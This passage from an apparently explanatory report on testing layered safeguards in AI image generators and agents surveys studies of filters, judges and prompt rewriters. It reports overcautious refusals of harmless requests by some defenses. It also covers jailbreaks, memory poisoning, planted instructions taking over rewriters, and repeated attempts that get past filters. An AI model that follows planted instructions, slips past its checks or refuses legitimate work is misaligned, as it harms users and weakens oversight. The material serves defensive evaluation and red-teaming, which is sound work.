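The older models seemed safe mostly because they drew badly, and Leng and colleagues gave the same explanation for the safer results of older generators. When users supplied pictures rather than text alone, GPT-Image-2's conditional rate rose to 22.8% for combining two pictures and 26.9% for editing one, so the problem was smaller but still common.

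The result for FLUX.1 is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used FLUX.1 to choose the prompts. They kept prompts for which its picture showed the intended things, then had experts remove pictures that lacked the intended meaning. This selection made FLUX.1 almost certain to fail. The other models did not have this disadvantage, and the trend among them is the same.

The judging software is another reason for caution, because its scores correlated well with human ratings on the researchers' own pictures (0.83) but only moderately on combinations it hadn't seen in training (0.49). The unsafe examples in its training data were the pictures that contained both things, so it may partly have learned to treat any picture containing both as unsafe. That would push every conditional rate toward zero.

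A check on each concept misses these pictures, just as it would approve the dog and the torn book, because the harm is in what a viewer infers from seeing the concepts together. That inference can depend on culture and current events. Zhang and colleagues examined FLUX.1's attention and found links to the separate concepts but no distinct sign of the harmful meaning. Removing concepts from a model doesn't help much, because each one has many legitimate uses. The method that raised the defense rate most on Stable Diffusion XL, from 22.8% to 44.6% on ten of the pairs, also reduced the model's success with unrelated concepts from 88.5% to 71.4%.

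A rewriter could complete such a combination by itself. If a user asks for a dog in a study and the rewriter adds a torn exercise book for atmosphere, the result is amplification, even though the request and the addition would each pass a check. The paper's experiments didn't cover this, but adding plausible objects is a large part of an image rewriter's job.

### Can a check on the final output settle the matter?

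If every output must pass a final check that never approves anything harmful, the system releases nothing harmful, whatever the rewriter and the generator did earlier. The developer doesn't need to understand how the parts interact.

The logic is sound, and it gives an image service with a single exit a good reason to put more resources into the final check than into the rewriter. But the conclusion depends on the assumption about the final check, and that check can fail too.

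Zhang and colleagues' tests of existing filters show that that assumption can be far from true. On harmful combinations generated by FLUX.1, the best filter that checked only the picture caught 52.9%, and Stable Diffusion's own safety filter caught none. A filter that checked only the prompt caught 83.1%, which weakens the researchers' argument that text filters overlook combinations. Checking both the prompt and the picture caught 92.1%.

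That last figure is less promising than it sounds because the filters also raised many false alarms. The published figures imply that the two filters together flagged about 35% of the safe pictures, nearly all because of the text filter, and few services could refuse that many legitimate requests. These mistakes barely affected the overall accuracy because the test set had more than ten unsafe pictures for each safe one.

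Training helped most with combinations the filters had already seen. One picture filter's detection rate rose from 21.5% to 90.6% when the test used the same pairs of concepts as the training set, but only to 68.3% when the pairs were new. Another filter reached 84.9% on familiar pairs and 69.9% on new ones. A developer who tested the trained filters on familiar pairs would greatly overestimate how well they protect users.

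Checks can work much better where the forbidden content is well defined. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters to stop a language model from helping with weapons of mass destruction. An earlier design checked the request and the answer separately. A newer one reads them together, so it can recognize a harmful answer that looks innocent on its own. Testers found 13 serious failures of the separate checks in 695,000 queries, and 2 failures of the joint check in 226,000.

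The rate fell by more than half, but there were so few failures that the difference could easily be due to chance. The results for the final version are stronger evidence. That version flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of testing nobody found an attack that got all eight test questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. It reasonably approximates the check the reply needs, for one narrow subject.

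Output filters have a theoretical limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, that there can be harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. They grant that a filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize, and their proof involves a model constructed to hide the harm. The result therefore matters little for a picture that anyone would recognize as violent, but more for a long business plan or a large program, where people may also struggle to foresee the consequences.

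Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem about filters that rewrite the prompt. If a hidden mark in the text could survive every edit of a certain kind, some harmful prompts can survive those edits too. A rewriter that changes nearly everything might destroy such a mark, so the theorem may not cover the image rewriters described earlier.

The reply also assumes that the system has one final output and that the harm is in it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, a perfect check on the stronger model would have approved its contribution, because that contribution was harmless. The harmful result came from another model, outside the control of the company behind the stronger one. Agents are hard to check even within one company, since an agent may send an e-mail or change a file long before it writes its final answer. A check would have to examine each action before it happened, together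 with the earlier actions needed to understand it. One developer running all the agents can build such a check, but if the agents belong to several companies, those companies would first have to share their records.

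## How to test the whole chain

Testing the parts separately can't establish whether a compound system is safe, so a developer also has to run an end-to-end test, sending requests through the complete system and judging what reaches the user. The developer can't tell from the final result alone what to repair, so a good test also records what each part passed to the next.

### What to record

For each request, the tester should save the user's wording, the rewritten text, the final output, and every filter's decision and any score it gives. If a filter blocks a request, the tester should let the request continue in a private copy of the system to see what the later parts would have done. OpenAI evidently did something like this with ChatGPT Images 2.0, since it published the share of forbidden pictures that each check would have caught.

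A human or model judge then labels the request, the rewritten text and the picture separately. For an image service, the labels usually indicate one kind of failure.

| Request | Rewritten text | Picture | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Pass-through |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Amplification, or takeover if the request contained planted instructions |
| Safe or unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Misreading, or pass-through that the judge of the text overlooked |
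| Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Pass-through that the generator happened not to carry out |

In the third case, a person has to read the text to tell the two explanations apart. A comparison of toxicity before and after rewriting, like the one for DALL·E 3, can't detect misreading because it doesn't include the picture. If the picture contains lettering, the judge also needs a copy of the picture with the words masked.

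The test record should name the version of every model that ran, which may not be the version the tester requested. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. In 50 of 112 batches, the provider answered with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Opus 5. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was the field in each reply that named the model.

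Detailed records also let other people recalculate the results. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that researchers had often calculated published attack success rates in incompatible ways. The existing records weren't detailed enough to correct this, so the team had to run new experiments.

### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose that everyone in a test makes an unsafe request. Write $A$ for the event that the input filter accepts the request, $R$ for the rewritten text still being unsafe, $G$ for the picture being unsafe, and $O$ for the output filter approving it. The chance that all four happen is

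$$P(A, R, G, O) = P(A)\; P(R \mid A)\; P(G \mid A, R)\; P(O \mid A, R, G)$$

The bar means "given that", so the last factor is the chance that the output filter approves an unsafe picture that has come through all the earlier steps.

In an invented example, the input filter accepts 400 of 1,000 unsafe requests. The rewriter leaves 100 of these unsafe, the generator turns 60 of the 100 into unsafe pictures, and the output filter approves 12 of the 60. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012, so 1.2% of the unsafe requests produce an unsafe picture that passes the whole chain.

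That figure covers only the cases in which the rewritten text was unsafe. The other 300 texts looked safe, but the generator may have misread some of them. If it drew 15 unsafe pictures from them and the output filter approved 9, the total rises to 2.1%. A developer who tracked only the unsafe texts would have missed more than 40% of the unsafe pictures that passed the filter.

The conditions in the formula are easy to overlook, but they can change the result by a factor of 100. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of unsafe cases. If their errors are independent, all three miss a case with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so 0.1% gets through. If they all miss the same cases, the second and third layers catch nothing the first missed, and 10% gets through. Testing each layer separately gives the same 10% miss rate either way.

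Safety engineers often picture layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only where the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this model to AI and asks how far different safety techniques share their failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, show how to calculate the exact share of cases that two layers both miss. Write $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the layers' miss rates and $r$ for the correlation between their errors. The share is

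$$m_1 m_2 + r\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{m_i - m_i^2}$$

If the correlation is zero, only the simple product of the miss rates remains.

Yang's study measured how often different safeguards miss the same actions. It tested a set of 174 fixed rules and four language models as judges on 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, almost exactly what independence predicts.

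So adding a simple rule layer to a model judge can help more than adding a second model judge. But 473 of the 560 actions came from two collections that helped shape the rules. On the third collection, the rules missed 52.9%, and their errors overlapped more with the judges' errors. Also, nobody in the study was trying to get past the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

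Yang also found that a layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other layers. Extra rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when escalations to a human counted as misses, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude blocklist missed 85.7% of the actions, yet it caught two or three of the actions that each group had let through.

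Adding more layers doesn't help when something disables all of them at once. *SAGE* (2026) proves that if such a common cause may occur with probability $\gamma$, no number of extra layers can guarantee a joint miss rate below $\gamma$. Its examples are shared training data, base models and policies. A rewriter and a checker built on the same language model share at least a base model.

### Testing the assembled system

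Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how well results for separate layers predict the result for a complete system. They protected Vicuna, an open chatbot, with six safeguards and had an automated attacker try 100 harmful tasks against each one, repeating the experiment three times. On average, 47.3% of the tasks got past every safeguard when the attacker faced them one at a time, and 57.3% got through when it faced all six together.

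Some of the gap may be due to chance, because a task counted toward the estimate only if it succeeded in six separate searches, but it had to succeed in only one search of the assembled system. The safeguards also interfere with one another, since some alter the prompt or instructions that the next one receives. A developer who relied on the estimate would have thought the system safer than it was. The best single safeguard let through 64.7%, and adding the other five reduced that by only about 7 percentage points.

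The estimate was less accurate for harmless requests. Based on the separate tests, the system was expected to refuse 60 of 100 harmless prompts after a seventh safeguard was added. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. A rewriter could cause similar refusals in an image service if its wording made an innocent request look suspicious to the next filter.

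### Removed and introduced harms

A tester can measure a rewriter's effect with a paired test, which runs the same requests with and without the rewriter. In one invented example, 300 of 1,000 requests produce unsafe outputs without the rewriter, and 120 do with it.

| | Unsafe with the rewriter | Safe with the rewriter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe without the rewriter | 100 | 200 | 300 |
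| Safe without the rewriter | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The rewriter removed 200 harms and introduced 20, a net reduction of 180. The 20 matter because those users would have received a safe response if the developer had left their requests alone. A tester who used different requests with and without the rewriter would see only that the rate of harm had fallen from 30% to 12%.

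Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in a review of jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) in AI agents. One defense they tested has a language model paraphrase each prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the average success rate of nine attack methods from 34.0% to 0.67%, but on a different set of plainly worded harmful prompts, unsafe answers rose from 2.5% to 6.5%. This increase may be partly chance, because it is only about eight prompts out of 200 and the published totals don't show which prompts changed. A possible explanation is that paraphrasing destroys the wording an attack relies on but also softens a blunt request enough for the model to accept it.

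Chance is a serious problem in paired tests because the outputs of both the rewriter and the generator vary from run to run. Suppose 125 of the 1,000 requests each have a 20% chance of giving an unsafe picture, with or without the rewriter. With one run in each condition, about 125 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 20 of them will be safe without the rewriter and unsafe with it, and another 20 or so will change the other way. Chance alone could therefore explain all 20 introduced harms in the example.

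McNemar's test, which Alotaibi and Ahmed used for their comparisons, counts only the requests whose result changed. If the rewriter had no effect, about as many results should get better as get worse. If 200 get better and 20 get worse, that is very strong evidence that the rewriter helps overall, but it doesn't show that the rewriter caused any particular one of the 20 to get worse.

To tell whether the rewriter makes a request's results less safe, the tester needs to run each request several times with the rewriter and several times without it. If a request gives an unsafe picture in two of ten runs either way, the rewriter probably made no difference. If it gives none in ten runs without the rewriter and eight in ten with it, the rewriter almost certainly did. Among 1,000 requests, a few will look bad by chance, so the tester should run the worst ones again and judge them only on the new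 runs.

Each run should start from the user's request and include a new rewrite. The tester can then generate several pictures from one rewritten prompt to find out whether the danger comes from chance differences in the rewriting or in the image generation. Ten runs of 1,000 requests in both conditions would produce 20,000 pictures. At about five cents each, the price in the Fudan study for GPT-Image-2, they would cost $1,000, which a company can easily afford.

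It also helps to run the attack twice without safeguards and compare the results. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attack on the unprotected chatbot, the correlation between the two sets of successes was only 0.62. Without that comparison, they might have credited the safeguards with a pattern that the attack produced by itself.

### Fifty attempts are not one attempt

A user who doesn't get the desired picture can try again. If each attempt fails to stop the harm with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $K$ attempts is

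$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

A failure rate of 2% per attempt gives a $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$ chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts. The system can therefore look quite safe in a test with one attempt per request and still fail against most people who keep trying.

The 64% applies only if every request has the same 2% chance of failing on each attempt. If instead 2% of requests always fail and the rest never do, 50 attempts at each request still produce failures for only 2% of them. The average failure rate is 2% in both cases, and it can be 2% in any case between them, so the tester can tell them apart only by repeating individual requests.

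Chouldechova and colleagues show how much the number of attempts can distort a comparison. In one published study, an attack method counted as successful on a prompt if the best of its 392 responses was harmful, while its rival got only one response per prompt. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per response produces at least one success about 98% of the time. The study reported success rates of 89% for the method with many attempts and 31% for its rival, but these figures can't be used to compare the methods because the number of attempts differed.

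The same team sent 160 unaltered prompts to an older Llama model 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on this model with a slightly different judge. Some of the prompts, such as a request for tips on adult dating apps, were hardly harmful, so the 83% figure is a poor measure of real danger. Still, the result suggests that sending the same prompt many times may explain much of the success that researchers credited to clever attacks.

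### What a clean result can prove

The rarer a failure is, the more prompts a test needs before finding no failures is good evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 independent prompts are enough to detect a 1% harm rate with reasonable confidence, since a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 299 with a probability of $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%. Detecting a 0.1% rate with the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts, and a 0.001% rate takes about 300,000. Fifty attempts at each of six requests don't count as 300 independent prompts, because they cover only six kinds of danger.

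Testers can make a clean result more convincing by using skilled attacks as well as by running more ordinary prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled testing campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign finds nothing, that is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that produce no harm would be for a harm rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The attacks have to be strong enough to distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, and those in the weak prompt injection benchmarks often weren't.

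Testing with one kind of strong attack may not be enough. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a safety classifier reduced the success of one automated attack from 74% to 3%. A different attack, with about a thirtieth of the computation, got past the same classifier 19% of the time.

### Judges that disagree

Everything so far assumes that the judge is right about which outputs are unsafe. Let $\alpha$ be the true unsafe rate, $t$ the share of unsafe outputs that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of safe outputs that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the tester should expect to measure:

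$$\text{measured rate} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

When failures are rare, even a small error rate on safe outputs can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a system produces unsafe pictures 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the safe ones. The measured failure rate is then 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%, and most of that is false alarms.

The judge's errors may also differ between the systems a tester compares. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. A rewriter makes prompts longer and pictures more detailed, so a judge may well make different mistakes with and without it. The tester should compare the judge's ratings with people's ratings in both conditions.

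In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge affects the measured rate of harmful answers. They reviewed 76 papers that tested the safety of language models and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They also applied eight common judges to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. According to human labels, 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's were harmful. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

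Two of the judges gave opposite results on which model was safer. One classifier made the newer model look safer because it missed most of that model's fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool made the newer model look less safe because it flagged 32 refusals, mostly for mentioning bombs or weapons. A judge like that would also penalize a rewriter for politely declining a request.

The unsafe rate also depends on the cutoff. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as unsafe and 1.3% when only 5s did. A single researcher assigned all the human labels, so they are a consistent point of comparison but not ground truth.

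Automated judges of images have similar problems. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares three moderation systems with human labels for 1,500 generated images. Eight people did the labeling, and each image received at least four votes. The table shows the results for OpenAI's system. Precision is the share of flagged images that people also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful images that the system flagged.

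| Type of content | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 98.2% | 30.4% |
| Violence | 93.4% | 68.6% |
| Self-harm | 93.3% | 14.9% |
| Hate speech | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 5.2% | 8.2% |

The tool was nearly always right when it flagged sexual content, but it missed about 70% of such content. For stereotypes, all three systems did no better than chance. It is not surprising that OpenAI's tool failed there, since it has no category for stereotypes and, the researchers say, none for hate speech in the form they needed.

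For sexual content and self-harm, many of the tool's misses were due to its high cutoff. It ranked harmful pictures above harmless ones well over 90% of the time, so a lower cutoff would have caught more harmful pictures but caused some false alarms. The researchers also counted mildly harmful pictures as harmful, which lowers the recall of a tool that flags only more serious cases.

These figures matter for several earlier results, because researchers have often used OpenAI's tool as their judge. In Leng and colleagues' study, its labels matched people's on most pictures, but a judge can achieve that by labelling safe pictures correctly while missing many unsafe ones. Precision and recall are therefore more useful than a single agreement rate.

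### Old success rates under stricter criteria

In *RISE*, a September 2026 study, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues at White Circle attacked commercial image generators. They first wrote strict criteria for a successful attack for each kind of forbidden content, tried them in small pilot runs, and revised them wherever the judge had counted harmless pictures as successes. They froze the criteria before making the comparisons they report.

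Team members labeled about 1,300 pictures as harmless, borderline or explicit, and only explicit ones counted as violations. The researchers used these labels to calibrate a model judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, by choosing its instructions and cutoff so that its verdicts matched the human labels as closely as possible.

Older judges did badly on the same labels. The detector NudeNet found only 8% of the nudity violations in DALL·E 3's pictures. InternVL2, a general vision-language model, found 79%, but only about a third of the pictures it flagged were violations. Gemini found 70%, and about two thirds of the pictures it flagged were violations. Gemini was clearly better, but not good enough for the researchers to publish its verdicts without a human check.

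| Image generator | Success according to Gemini | Success confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% |

These rates are the share of prompts for nudity that produced at least one violation in three pictures. Even with the calibrated judge, the measured rate for DALL·E 3 was nearly double the confirmed rate. The confirmed rates may also be somewhat low, because people checked only the pictures Gemini had flagged, and Gemini misses some violations.

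The 13% figure is the highest for nudity, not for all forbidden content. For other content, Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied the judge's rate by its precision on a labeled sample, which gave 47.0% for self-injury with Nano Banana 2 and 31.0% for hateful pictures with GPT-Image-2. These estimates are less certain because people agreed less about such pictures and, for some estimates, only one person had labeled the sample.

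Earlier attack methods did far worse under the new criteria. RPG-RT, a method published in 2025, had a reported success rate of 31.33% on DALL·E 3. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran it themselves, NudeNet counted 17 of 33 prompts (52%) as successes, but the calibrated judge accepted only 3 of 990 pictures (0.3%). People could not confirm any success on DALL·E 3 for three other methods.

The fall from 52% to 0.3% is somewhat exaggerated, because one figure counts prompts and the other counts pictures. If the 990 pictures came from the same 33 prompts, the three violations could have come from as many as three prompts, or 9% of them. OpenAI may also have blocked the older attacks since their developers published them, and the researchers describe their versions of these attacks as a best effort. But both judges assessed the same pictures in the RPG-RT comparison, so better filters can't explain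 why their verdicts differed.

Human raters don't always agree on how to label a picture. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several people, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. In the RISE study it was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and 0.24 to 0.38 for the other categories. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found about 0.85 for sexual content and violence, and just over 0.6 for stereotypes and hate speech. Their pictures came from open models without filters and were probably more clear-cut than those from an attack on a well-protected service, which tend to be borderline. All eight of their raters also had the same cultural background, which may have made agreement easier. A tester therefore can't assume that an agreement figure from another study applies to their own test.

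### Unsafe steps behind a safe answer

When a system takes actions as well as giving answers, a judge who examines only the final output can miss most of what went wrong. Mia and colleagues examined the plans, memory, tool use and final answers of an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B. One attack on the planning stage raised the share of unsafe plans from 26.0% to 91.5%, but the share of unsafe final answers fell slightly, from 13.5% to 11.5%.

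When the model checked its own answers, no final answers were unsafe, but 93.6% of the plans still were. The same check also eliminated unsafe answers under another attack, which plants false material in the agent's memory, but 95.7% of the memory entries remained unsafe. The agent could use those entries in a later task, and the check might not catch an unsafe answer that results. A small model did the work and another model judged it, so the exact percentages may not carry over to stronger agents.

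The paraphraser that Datta and colleagues studied also followed planted instructions while the final answers looked safe. In an image service, an unsafe rewritten prompt may do no harm if the output filter blocks the picture. But the prompt can still do harm if the service shows it to the user or reuses it to make a variation on the picture.

### What to publish

A published test should give enough detail for a reader to judge the result and for another team to repeat it:

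- The exact versions of the rewriter, generator, filters and judge, with the dates of the test. Companies change these without much notice, and a result for one combination may not hold for the next.
- The languages tested, with separate results for each. DALL·E 3's protection varied widely between languages, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested only English prompts.
- The number of attempts per request, the failure rate per attempt, and whether one failure was enough to count. The report should also state whether the attackers knew the defense and could adapt to it.
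- The judge's instructions and cutoff, its precision and recall, and how well people agreed with one another. People should label some of the outputs that the judge approved, because otherwise nobody can estimate what it missed. The treatment of unclear cases matters as well. In Yang's study, five conclusions reversed depending on whether passing an action to a human reviewer counted as stopping it.
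- The harmless requests that the system spoiled, either by refusing them or by changing what the user wanted. Two of the 16 defenses in Mia and colleagues' tests allowed no unsafe answers on one set of prompts, but they also refused every harmless request in it. Paraphrasing raised such refusals from 8.0% to 33.2% with Llama.

The test should also include results with each layer removed in turn, and then with all of them removed. OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 lacked such results for the rewriter. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that two of their seven safeguards blocked none of 800 attack prompts. The errors of those two were perfectly correlated, which might have looked like a shared weakness if the researchers hadn't also tested the chatbot with no safeguards and got exactly the same answers. Usually only the developer can switch off the layers of a commercial service, so the company or auditors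 with special access have to run this part of the test.
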